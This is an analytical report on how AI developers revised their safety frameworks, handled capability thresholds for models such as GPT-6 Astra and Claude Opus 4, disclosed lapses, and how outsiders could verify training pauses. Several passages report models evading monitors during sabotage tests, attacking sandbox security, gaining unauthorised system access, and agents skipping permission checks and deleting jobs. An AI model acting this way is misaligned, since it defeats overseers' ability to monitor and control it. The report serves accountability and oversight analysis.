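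Their comparison of the three courses is persuasive if one accepts that Anthropic was never going to pause. That assumption is hard to test now, because the company withdrew the promise before it came due. An outsider who had relied on the promise learned in February 2026 that what mattered was how easily Anthropic could amend it. The text had always allowed the company to do so with only its own board's approval.

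### Rivals in the other frameworks

OpenAI's revision of April 2025 also combined announced and unannounced changes. Its 2023 framework had rated models at four levels in four areas, including their ability to persuade people. The new version kept two levels and stopped tracking persuasion as a danger, leaving it to the company's other rules. OpenAI announced both changes, but Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at the company, pointed out another that was missing from its list of changes. OpenAI had planned to test versions of a model that it had trained further to bring out dangerous abilities. The new version required such tests only for models whose weights OpenAI meant to release.

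Adler gives the example of a changed test. The wording of the thresholds may stay the same, but a model is less likely to reach them if the testers no longer push it as hard.

OpenAI also added an exception that lets it adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The public acknowledgement would be the most useful of these to outsiders, because it would give them a dated record of a decision otherwise made in private.

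Google DeepMind's second version, published in February 2025, recommended a level of security for each threshold, whereas the first had left safeguards to later decisions. This made the framework easier to check. But the company described some of these measures as recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It did not promise to announce when it was relying on this condition.

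By early 2025, all three companies had made some of their promises conditional on what the others do. Each can point to the others as a reason to do less, and an outsider can't predict what any of them must do without knowing what the other two are doing.

OpenAI announced another rewrite in August 2026. Anyone checking its conduct needs the version in force when the trigger was reached. OpenAI determined on 1 September that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, so the April 2025 text sets out its obligations for that model. A later rewrite can change its obligations for the next model.

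### What a dated record catches in medicine

Medical researchers have dealt with a similar problem for longer. A team that runs a drug trial is supposed to register beforehand which outcomes it will measure. Otherwise it could measure twenty, find one that appeared to improve by chance, and present that one as the purpose of the trial. The team may have good reasons to change the outcomes later, but it should disclose the change when it publishes.

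In a project called COMPare, published in 2019, Ben Goldacre and colleagues at Oxford checked whether articles on medical trials reported the outcomes the researchers had specified in advance. They examined 67 trials that had appeared in five leading medical journals over six weeks in late 2015. On average, the articles correctly reported 76 percent of the primary outcomes, which are the ones a trial is mainly designed to measure, and 55 percent of the secondary ones. The articles also included an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial that the researchers had not declared as additions.

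The team judged that 58 of the 67 trials needed a correction and wrote to the journals about each one. The journals published 23 of the letters, after a median delay of 99 days.

The dated record let people with no access to the trials detect the switches, but someone had to compare the documents, and editors could ignore the result. Switches still occurred, even in journals that had endorsed rules against them, and most were not corrected.

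AI safety frameworks lack some of what made COMPare possible. A trial registry is a separate body that keeps dated copies of each registration, whereas an AI developer keeps its own policy and writes its own changelog. Registered outcomes are also usually specific, such as deaths within 30 days, so the COMPare team could mark each one as reported or missing. Nobody could do that with a phrase like "significantly help" unless the developer also registered the test, the baseline and the cut-off.

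### Who watches the texts?

METR lists AI companies' published policies with their versions. The Midas Project, a small watchdog group, monitors the companies' policy pages for edits, including unannounced ones. When a company replaces a document at the same address, archived copies of the page can show the earlier text.

The texts now change more often. Anthropic issued four versions between September 2023 and May 2025 and, according to the dates in its latest changelog, five more between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Someone who compares each version only with the one before it may find every change minor and miss how much the policy has changed overall. For example, the exception for rivals looks very different in the 2026 version than in the 2023 version.

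Careful readers also overlook things. Williams and Freund are specialists analyzing a 19-page document that had attracted a great deal of attention, yet they updated their analysis in March 2026 to add information on Anthropic's promise to match rivals' better safeguards. Minor revisions by less prominent companies may not be read closely by anyone.

A tracker also has to decide which edits matter. Software can highlight every altered word, but it would mark a corrected comma the same way as the new definition of a sophisticated insider. To see why that definition mattered, a reader had to know that Anthropic was about to apply the standard for the first time, and in mid-May 2025 only people inside the company knew when that would happen.

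## What did developers do when a trigger was reached?

Between May 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced several models that had crossed, or may have crossed, one of their capability thresholds. Four of these announcements were the company's first at that level of danger, so they gave people their first chance to compare the company's promise with what it did.

In the table, "kept under altered terms" means the company loosened the wording of its promise shortly beforehand and then met the looser version. "Cannot tell" means the public evidence is consistent with both a kept promise and a broken one.

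| Model | Promise in force | Determination | Response | What outsiders could confirm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Apply the ASL-3 standards unless Anthropic can rule out a crossing | Anthropic could not rule out a crossing for CBRN weapons | Release under ASL-3 | Whether the public version refuses, but not how well Anthropic guards the weights | Kept under altered terms, with a gap that came to light later |
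| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Don't deploy a High model until the risk is "sufficiently minimized" | OpenAI treated it as High for biology | Release with added safeguards | Whether the public version refuses | Cannot tell |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | As above, plus safeguards against misaligned behaviour in large-scale internal use | OpenAI treated it as High for cybersecurity | Release with added safeguards | Whether the public version refuses, but nothing about internal use | Cannot tell |
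| GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026 | Halt development until OpenAI has specified Critical standards, and minimise the risk during development and before release | Crossing not ruled out on 7 August, crossing announced on 1 September | Partial pauses, then a release with limits on cyber work | The release date and the limits on access, but not which internal work stopped | Cannot tell |

### Three releases with added safeguards

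Anthropic had promised to treat a model as dangerous unless it could show otherwise, and it did so with Opus 4 on the day of release. But eight days earlier, it had narrowed its definition of adequate security. Outsiders could test the new filters by trying to get weapons advice from the model, but they couldn't check whether the filters covered every way of accessing it. It later emerged that the filters had not been running on one of them.

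ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on the web, was OpenAI's first model at the High level for biology. That level concerns help for novices with known threats. OpenAI had described its preparations in June 2025, a month before the release.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on whether its safeguards "sufficiently" reduced the risk. OpenAI gives examples of suitable safeguards but warns readers not to treat them as a definitive checklist. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the framework, found the directions on misuse reasonable but said it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". It also found the security principles too general to judge how secure the company would be. An outsider who knew every safeguard on ChatGPT agent could therefore still be unable to tell whether OpenAI had met its own standard.

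For GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, the framework added a duty that does not apply in biology. A model that is High for cybersecurity also needs safeguards against its own misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use. According to the framework, this danger arises when a model combines hacking ability with "Long-range Autonomy", the ability to carry out long tasks without direction. A company could argue that the duty applies only to models with both abilities, but the wording of the duty does not include that condition.

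A watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own commitments and California law with this release. OpenAI disputes the accusation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

### What OpenAI had promised for a Critical model

Astra is the most demanding case so far because it is the only one in which the promise covered development as well as release. For a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". The company also has a general duty to minimise the risk during development.

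OpenAI can end the halt once it has specified the standards, which is easier than implementing them. A company could write its standards in a week and resume training, and would then be bound only by the vaguer duty to minimise risk.

The text is also unclear about when the halt begins. Training produces a dangerous ability before the company's tests detect it, and the company may then take weeks more to make a determination. The framework partly addresses this delay by also requiring additional safeguards during development for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach the Critical level, but it does not clearly extend the halt to those models.

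OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached this threshold. Its 1 September announcement that Astra had crossed the threshold still linked to the April 2025 version. An expectation is weaker than a promise, but OpenAI still reached its highest danger level with rules it had not considered finished for that purpose.

### What stopped and what continued

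OpenAI described its response in posts on 7 August, 18 August and 1 September. Much of the halted work was reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped or held back | What continued or restarted | Status of Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face break-in in July | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access; for two weeks, RL training of the latest models intended for deployment | Individual workloads, as OpenAI cleared them | No finding announced |
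| 7 August | Internal Astra activities that did not meet new security controls | Astra activities that met them | Crossing not ruled out |
| 18 August | "A significant number" of Astra workloads, and the largest planned RL run | Some Astra training and testing, and smaller-scale training | Crossing not ruled out |
| 28 August | Some smaller experimental runs | The large RL run, which was for future versions of Astra | Crossing not ruled out |
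| 1 September | Some smaller experimental runs | The large run, and preparations for release | Crossed |
| 3 September | | Release began | Crossed |

The large run had resumed four days before OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical. Release began 27 days after the company first said it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical.

The two-week pause in RL training, the best-known part of the response, was at least partly a reaction to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI wrote in its September account that it paused this training after the incident to harden its systems, and that the incident had not involved Astra. Only the 7 August pause, which covered Astra work below the new security bar, followed directly from the threshold concern.

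Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a broader reason. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes him as writing that the company had always said it would act if capabilities "were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". That is a judgement about the company's overall position, and it could justify a pause even if no model had crossed a threshold.

Even so, OpenAI reported that the measures caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring used computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of the work being monitored. If the monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. After 7 August, OpenAI extended this monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. The figures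 and the description of the system are OpenAI's own.

### Did OpenAI keep its promise to halt?

OpenAI treats the promise mainly as a requirement for safeguards. In the Astra system card, OpenAI wrote that its framework "requires safeguards even for internal deployment" and that it paused non-compliant work until it could bring that work up to standard. On this reading, OpenAI kept its promise. It found early signs of danger, stopped the activities that lacked protection, and let the rest continue.

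The timing also supports OpenAI if the halt begins only with a formal determination. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) noted in August that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not classified Astra as Critical. When OpenAI did so on 1 September, it could describe the safeguards it thought such a model needed, so it arguably had no reason to halt.

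Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would "slow down development on Astra" until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. On a more literal reading, though, the framework requires a "halt" for a Critical model without specified standards, and it makes no exception for work in a secure environment. If Astra already had Critical abilities on 7 August and OpenAI had not yet specified its Critical standards, any further development broke the promise on this reading.

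Whether OpenAI kept its promise therefore depends on when it specified those standards. Its post of 7 August lists stricter controls without calling them the Critical standard. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that in the weeks since the break-in it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements. If those requirements were the standard, OpenAI kept the promise on its own reading, but on the other reading it did so only if it had settled them by 7 August. OpenAI could resolve most of this uncertainty by publishing the standard and the date the company approved it.

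Even then, the promise would have restrained OpenAI less than it appears to. OpenAI decides when to make the determination that starts the halt, and it writes the standards for ending it. In the 25 days between its warning and its determination, it could prepare so thoroughly that it never had to halt. That may be good for safety, since the purpose of a warning is to prompt early preparation. But a reader who expected "halt further development" to stop work on the model would have been wrong, even if OpenAI followed the promise exactly.

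In August, Mowshowitz wrote that companies should honour their thresholds even when they think a crossing shouldn't count, because "that is what commitments are for". He also thought that OpenAI and Anthropic had so far made what seemed like good release decisions, given what they knew. These opinions are compatible because a company can act sensibly without being bound by what it wrote.

### Were the safeguards ready for release?

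OpenAI announced in the same post that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of releasing it. OpenAI declined to give a specific date for general availability, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). It began the release two days later and published the system card only that day, so readers could not check the claim beforehand.

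Some of the evidence is encouraging. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Further filters are meant to catch the roughly one in twelve that Astra did not refuse. OpenAI also gave both models its hardest hacking tasks in a simulation where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Astra never tried to, while Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried in 56 percent of tests.

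Six days after release, OpenAI added to the system card that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings. It asked readers to weigh such results alongside Astra's remaining failures and its awareness of being tested. This caution matters most for the simulation, because OpenAI modelled it on an incident it had already studied closely.

Monitoring may be the weakest point. OpenAI kept developing Astra partly because it counts on monitors that read the model's reasoning to catch unauthorised actions, both inside the company and among customers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, Sol, and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain acts of sabotage. But OpenAI had to instruct the model to do this, and found it less likely than Sol to violate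 restrictions overall.

Outside testing was probably too short to be conclusive. The software vendor MindStudio wrote on its blog that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had about three days to examine Astra.

Users could at least see that OpenAI had imposed limits. It initially reserved advanced cyber work for a small group of testers and warned everyone else that the new checks might stop legitimate tasks. OpenAI did not invoke its exception for cases where rivals have weaker safeguards in any of the three posts. This is reasonable evidence that OpenAI followed its procedure for releasing a Critical model, but much weaker evidence that the remaining risk was acceptable, since that depends on OpenAI's own judgement of what is sufficient.

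### Lapses that the companies reported themselves

A company can announce a safeguard in good faith and still leave part of its business without it. The clearest example began with the first event in the table, when Anthropic put its ASL-3 protections into effect in May 2025. The protections included classifiers, programs that block conversations about making biological weapons, but these did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rated the models' answers.

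The gap lasted until April 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people had this access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic had not. According to ai.rud.is, the setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, so the company had no alerts to review.

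Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 risk report, fifteen months after the gap began. ai.rud.is reports that the company had not noticed it earlier and does not credit any outsider with finding it. Anthropic then used another of its models to search the transcripts it still had. The search flagged 62 transcripts, excluding deliberate safety tests, and Anthropic found no evidence of worrying misuse in them.

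The company also reasoned that serious help with a weapon would take sustained conversations over weeks. That is probably right, but it is less reassuring here because the contractors averaged about 2,700 exchanges each, so at least some of them had that kind of prolonged access.

The protections on Opus 4 covered less than the announcement suggested, and no test of the public product could have revealed the gap. In 2025, a careful outsider would have concluded that Anthropic had applied the protections it promised, and the company probably believed so too. Whether the gap broke the letter of the promise depends on how the ASL-3 standard treats people whom a vendor has vetted.

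Anthropic's report contains other lapses:

- In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get a key to Anthropic's models. The restricted Claude Mythos Preview was within their reach for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and reported that nobody had accessed model weights or customer data.
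- An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, outside the company's logging and automated monitoring. It started further agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone.

In July 2026, Anthropic also disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The earliest case dated from April and went undetected for roughly three months, according to a letter to the company from the office of US Representative Casar. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, Anthropic began the review that found the incidents. Its own systems might have found them eventually, but had not done so by then. According to ai.rud.is, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all occurred in a category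 of traffic from which its monitor sampled 0.2 percent of exchanges.

OpenAI had a similar gap. When it retested its safeguards after the Hugging Face break-in, it believed that those on its public products would have prevented it, but the model that broke in was running in an internal evaluation. OpenAI also acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every training run or test in which a model could use tools. This is relevant to the promise that applied to GPT-5.3-Codex and later models, because the framework required protection against misaligned behaviour in large-scale internal use. OpenAI could argue that an evaluation is not large-scale deployment, and the framework's wording is unclear on this.

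Anthropic had published milder admissions before, in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which described its first review of its own compliance. The company had completed one set of evaluations three days late and had been unclear about how and where to record changes to its provisional tests. On some tests, it could have drawn slightly better performance from its models with standard techniques.

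Anthropic judged that these shortcomings posed minimal risk because its models were still far enough below the thresholds. This is plausible for a three-day delay. Weak elicitation is more serious in principle, because the same error would have been riskier with a model closer to a threshold. Anthropic concluded from the review that it needed to track compliance better and make its policy more flexible.

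### What the record leaves out

The table includes only triggers that a developer chose to disclose, or at least did not keep secret. It cannot include crossings that a company missed or concealed, so the cases outsiders see differ systematically from the rest.

If developers disclose the promises they keep more readily than those they break, the public record will overstate how often they keep them. Suppose, for example, that developers' models cross ten thresholds, and the developers keep six of their promises and break four. If they announce all six kept promises but only one broken one, developers will appear to keep 86 percent of their promises, when the true figure is 60 percent.

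A trigger can also be dropped before anyone has to act on it, as happened with the draft thresholds that xAI's Grok 4 had exceeded. Mowshowitz predicts that if a leading company's model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find another way to ignore the event. He also expects these companies to act on an obvious danger that their thresholds miss, so a missing threshold isn't necessarily a sign of bad faith.

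The self-reported lapses are some evidence against the worst suspicions, since a company determined to hide every embarrassment would not have told the public about 133 million unfiltered exchanges. The August report moderately improved Mowshowitz's opinion of Anthropic, and he wrote that he would have expected mistakes at least as bad, provided the company was not "silently omitting the worst of it". Outsiders have no way to measure what a report omits, so a developer could gain a reputation for candour by admitting moderate failures while hiding severe ones.

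All four events also ended with the company releasing the model. The response in the Astra case was the most burdensome, but OpenAI still continued some training throughout and began releasing the model within a month of its warning. None of the four events required a developer to stop for six months while a rival caught up.

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra comes closer to that situation, but the company did not tie the decision to a capability threshold. It is evidence that OpenAI will sometimes give up a release, but not that a written trigger would make it do so.

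## How could anyone confirm that a pause took place?

Suppose two AI companies each start training a new model on 5 January. One had planned to start on 10 November but waited eight weeks to improve its security. The other had always planned to start in January. Both announce that they delayed training for safety. Outsiders who haven't seen the original schedules can't tell from the start dates which company is telling the truth.

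To confirm a pause, an outsider needs to know what the company stopped, when it stopped and restarted, what it kept doing, and what it would have done otherwise. The last is usually the hardest to establish. If a company halts a run already under way, its records at least show that the run existed. But if it postpones a run that hasn't begun, the delay can be measured only against the company's own plan, which it has probably never published.

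### Five declared pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic declared five pauses between them in the second half of 2026. Three involved reinforcement learning (RL) or the simulated settings used for it, called RL environments. One involved pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. The fifth restricts how Anthropic uses a model after training.

| Declared pause | What stopped, and when | What continued | How the public learned of it | Outside confirmation |
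|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summer halt | RL training of its latest models intended for deployment, for two weeks; its largest planned RL run, until 28 August | Smaller training runs, tests, other research and product work | OpenAI's post of 18 August | None public |
| OpenAI's September pause | RL training and internal use of its frontier models, from 20 September to 1 October | Security tests using AI agents | OpenAI's own statements; it disclosed the restart on 23 October | None of the halt itself, though a software project confirmed a flaw that the tests found |
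| Anthropic's summer pause | Higher-risk RL environments and some cybersecurity tests, for several weeks | Other model development | Anthropic's post of 31 August, then its share prospectus | None public |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | The start of pretraining for its next model, moved from November to January | Other research, and releases of finished models | The prospectus of 26 October, then an essay of 30 November | None public |
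| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Use of a new frontier model to make later models more capable | Alignment, security and safety work | The essay of 30 November | None public |

Even the scope of a pause can be hard to establish. In its August announcement, OpenAI described the summer halt as a pause in RL training "on our latest models intended for deployment". Two weeks later, it said the pause covered "certain frontier training (including certain training for Astra)". These descriptions can both be true, but neither shows how many runs stopped or what share of the company's training they made up. Fortune (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products had continued.

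The September pause was wider. OpenAI began it after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. It disclosed this 22 days later. In mid-October, an outsider relying on the company's announcements could have believed the pause was still in force, although OpenAI had resumed training two weeks earlier.

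Outsiders can check one product of that pause. While testing its defences, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's maintainers have since released new versions and published a record of the flaw. This is good evidence that OpenAI did serious security work, but the company could have done the same work without stopping any training. Earlier in the year, METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

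Governments sometimes hear of these decisions too. In August, a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay Astra's release. This confirms that OpenAI told the government about the plan, but not that it carried the plan out.

### Had anyone promised these pauses?

OpenAI's September pause and Anthropic's pause of RL environments followed security incidents, as did at least part of OpenAI's summer halt. Neither company said that its safety framework required these pauses. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI employee who had noticed the unannounced change to its testing rules, told Fortune (2026) that the pauses were "a good first step". But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

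Anthropic set conditions for ending its summer pause. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and each reassigned team had to meet security exit criteria before returning to its old work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Such criteria give a pause a definite end, but they help outsiders only if the company publishes them along with evidence that it met them.

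The pretraining delay was also a new decision. Anthropic had disclosed it by 26 October, two weeks before announcing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, so the announcement can't have caused the delay.

The 14-day wait is the only one of the five that works as an if-then commitment, because each new frontier model will trigger it. The company made this promise on 30 November and has no record yet of keeping or breaking it.

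### Two accounts of one delay

Anthropic told investors about the pretraining delay five weeks before Amodei told the public. Both accounts are probably about the same model, though the company described the delay differently each time.

| | Share prospectus, 26 October | Amodei's essay, 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Length | "More than a month" | "At least six weeks" |
| Timing | Anthropic had "recently" chosen to delay | From November to January |
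| Purpose | To protect the model's weights and the company's intellectual property from theft | To protect the weights and to improve the model's alignment |
| Context | A list of risks to the business | A case for slowing the whole industry down |

The accounts are consistent, since six weeks is more than a month. But the second gives alignment as a purpose, which press reports of the prospectus do not mention. The essay's dates are also imprecise. A delay from November to January could last from 32 to 91 days, and "at least six weeks" only raises the minimum to 42.

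NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reported in October that the company had "paused training" of its next flagship model for more than a month. But if training was originally due to start in November, the company had no training to pause in October and could only have changed its plan. If NDTV was right that the delay had already happened, either there were two delays or the original date was earlier than Amodei implied. An outsider can't settle this without seeing the plan.

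In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced a delayed start for one run and said Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its safety and security by January. He did not claim to have paused AI development, and wrote that stopping or pausing it would be "both infeasible and undesirable".

### Why the prospectus adds some credibility

Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* explains that a company that wants to sell shares to the American public must tell investors about the risks to its business. Investors who buy the shares can sue if the registration documents contain a false statement about something important, and they generally don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Lawyers therefore check these documents line by line, more strictly than anyone checks a chief executive's essay.

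The software blog Tech Trenches is scathing about Anthropic's announcement but accepts this argument. Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, the blog's author believes that "something was moved", but he adds that the dates are still Anthropic's own.

A lawsuit is less of a threat here because investors usually sue companies that have made themselves look better than they were. Someone who bought shares after reading about a delay that never happened would have little reason to complain, since the company would be further ahead than they thought. The wording would also be hard to prove false, because "recently" and "more than a month" fit almost any change of schedule that autumn.

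Anthropic's incentives are a better reason to believe the filing, as they are for its later admission that it had met its research threshold. The company listed the delay among the things that might reduce its revenue and let rivals catch up. It is unlikely to have disclosed the delay to attract investors who value caution, because the disclosure appears in the middle of more than 90 pages of risk factors.

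The timing also helps, because Anthropic filed the prospectus before November began and so did not invent the delay at the end of the month to explain why no training run had started. But it could have known in October that the run would be late for an ordinary reason, such as unfinished data or a shortage of chips, and said the delay was for safety. The filing therefore makes it quite likely that the plan changed, but is much weaker evidence of why.

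### The natural gap, and the cost of moving people

One reader of StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether anyone could rule out that Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would now use its time and computing power for their later training anyway. The "delay" would then be the normal gap between two pretraining runs. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic had finished training at least two unreleased models by the autumn.

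Another reader replied that Anthropic was doing more than waiting, and that moving researchers to safety work is expensive. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from teams working on RL, pretraining and running models. It was moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. It had also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues.

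These are real sacrifices if the figures are right. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so 100 people are about 2 percent of its staff, but a much larger share of those who could lead a pretraining run. Staff moves are also easier to check than a date in a private calendar. Hundreds of people would know if their colleagues had not changed jobs, and some of them will eventually leave the company and talk.

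But the moves show that Anthropic put more effort into security, which it could have done as easily during a natural gap between runs as during a real delay. The pretraining team is easiest to spare between runs. Telling the two explanations apart requires evidence from before the decision, such as a dated schedule, a reservation of chips for November, or testimony from an employee who had expected to start work on the run that month.

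A third commenter expected someone to blow the whistle if Anthropic were using the announcement as cover to race ahead. That is a fair reason to doubt an outright lie, such as starting the run in November while claiming to wait, but a much weaker reason to doubt an exaggeration. If the November date was only ever a hopeful target, no employee would have seen the company do anything worth reporting.

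Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day of the essay announcing the delay, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Part of the rise probably came from index funds, which had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons, so it is weak evidence of what investors thought of the essay. Still, a company whose shares rise when it announces a delay has a weaker claim to have shown its sincerity by accepting a loss.

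### How much would a real delay change?

Even if Anthropic did move the run by six weeks, the effect on its most dangerous future models might be only a few days. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thought his model slightly underestimated the effect. The effect is small mainly because staff can keep finding better methods in the meantime, and the later run will benefit from them.

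In the same model, the 14-day wait has a larger effect, provided the company keeps to it throughout the period when AI is speeding up AI research. It would then delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. These are medians from a model of events that nobody has observed, so the exact numbers deserve little trust. The comparison is more useful, because it suggests that the 14-day wait, which got less attention, mattered more than the headline delay.

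The wait would also be hard to check, because an outsider would have to know when training ended, when staff first used the model to improve its successors, and what counts as improving them. Suppose that on the third day an engineer asks the new model to fix a fault in data-preparation software used by both the safety testers and the team building the next model. Anthropic and a critic could honestly disagree about whether this was safety work or a breach. Tech Trenches points out that Amodei's essay allows for an evaluator to judge which uses count as a breach, but does not commit anyone to checking the 14 days or publishing a log of which jobs used the model.

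Anthropic decides which models "advance the frontier" and so trigger the waiting period. It may also lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Amodei calls the arrangement an experiment, and the wait is far shorter than the one he wants the law to impose.

### What a pause leaves behind

Release dates are the easiest evidence to observe, but they show little about when a model was trained. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Neither release conflicts with the delay, because a company finishes pretraining a model well before releasing it. For the same reason, postponing a run from November to January would affect releases only much later, when a late release could have many other causes.

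Outsiders can more easily confirm that a company is holding back a finished model. Selected partners were using Anthropic's Mythos Preview from April, so people outside the company knew the model existed while the public couldn't use it. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anyone will be able to see when that pause ends, although Anthropic and others may disagree about whether a model counts as new or frontier.

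Monitoring electricity and chips may not reveal a pause, because expensive chips rarely stand idle. Large training runs need a great deal of both, and outsiders can gather some evidence of their use, since satellites can photograph a data centre and a power company can read its meter. But suppose a company with 100,000 chips cancels a training run that would have used 30,000 of them, and instead uses those chips to serve customers who have been waiting for a faster service. The site draws about as much power as before, so an outside observer sees no pause. The observer would see the same thing if the company had only pretended to cancel the run.

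OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company used its strongest models, and a great deal of computing power, to attack its own defences. From outside, its chips may therefore have looked as busy during its September pause as before it.

Detailed power readings could reveal more, because thousands of chips training one model together tend to work and wait at the same time, which makes the load rise and fall. Serving customers produces a less regular pattern. Reinforcement learning (RL) falls between the two, because the model spends much of its time producing attempts at a task, which uses chips in much the same way as answering customers. Several of the 2026 pauses were in RL, so power readings may be less useful for confirming them.

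Spending is even weaker evidence, because AI companies reserve computing power years ahead. Anthropic has committed to pay Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion for cloud computing "regardless of actual usage", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It would still owe this money during a pause. Its revenue is also growing too fast for anyone to pick out the effect of one postponed training run. Revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45 percent in three months.

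A cloud provider can see details that its customer's accounts don't show, such as which machines the customer has reserved as one large block and when it gives them up or uses them for something else. Google and Amazon could therefore supply part of the missing baseline for Anthropic. But both have invested in the company, Google competes with it, and neither has an obvious reason to publish this information.

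The remaining option is to rely on people with inside access. METR's staff stopped examining Anthropic's internal data on 29 October, before the November start date, so they could not have observed the delay itself. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, who could in principle check both the original plan and the restart.

### Checking a pause that several parties share

Verification matters more when one company's pause depends on another's, because each company has to be able to see whether its rivals have stopped. If it can't, it has a reason to suspect them and carry on. In June 2026, Anthropic offered to slow down if every rival did the same, which Tech Trenches called "a pledge that never has to be kept". Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as taking a similar position, in which the company would accept embedded evaluators even if its rivals didn't, but its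 other proposals for pacing AI had to apply to the whole industry.

The same problem exists between countries. Lifland argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks the United States would probably need an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate one. Amodei also wants coordination with China, and he welcomed a new hotline for the two governments to report AI incidents to each other. The hotline doesn't give either government a way to check whether the other has stopped training.

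Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research. Amodei would have the government block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. One clear advantage of a cap is that inspectors can count chips and hours without agreeing on how dangerous a model is. They would still have to separate research from ordinary business. A company at its limit would be tempted to describe an experiment as work for customers, and the two can be hard to tell apart in reinforcement learning.

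A stricter scheme would check the computation itself. Each party would declare its large data centres and list its planned training runs, which would supply the missing baseline. Each party's chips would keep records that nobody could alter. An inspector would then pick some of those records at random and ask the company to repeat the computation. Repeating work recorded as answering customers should produce the same answers, unless the record hid a training run.

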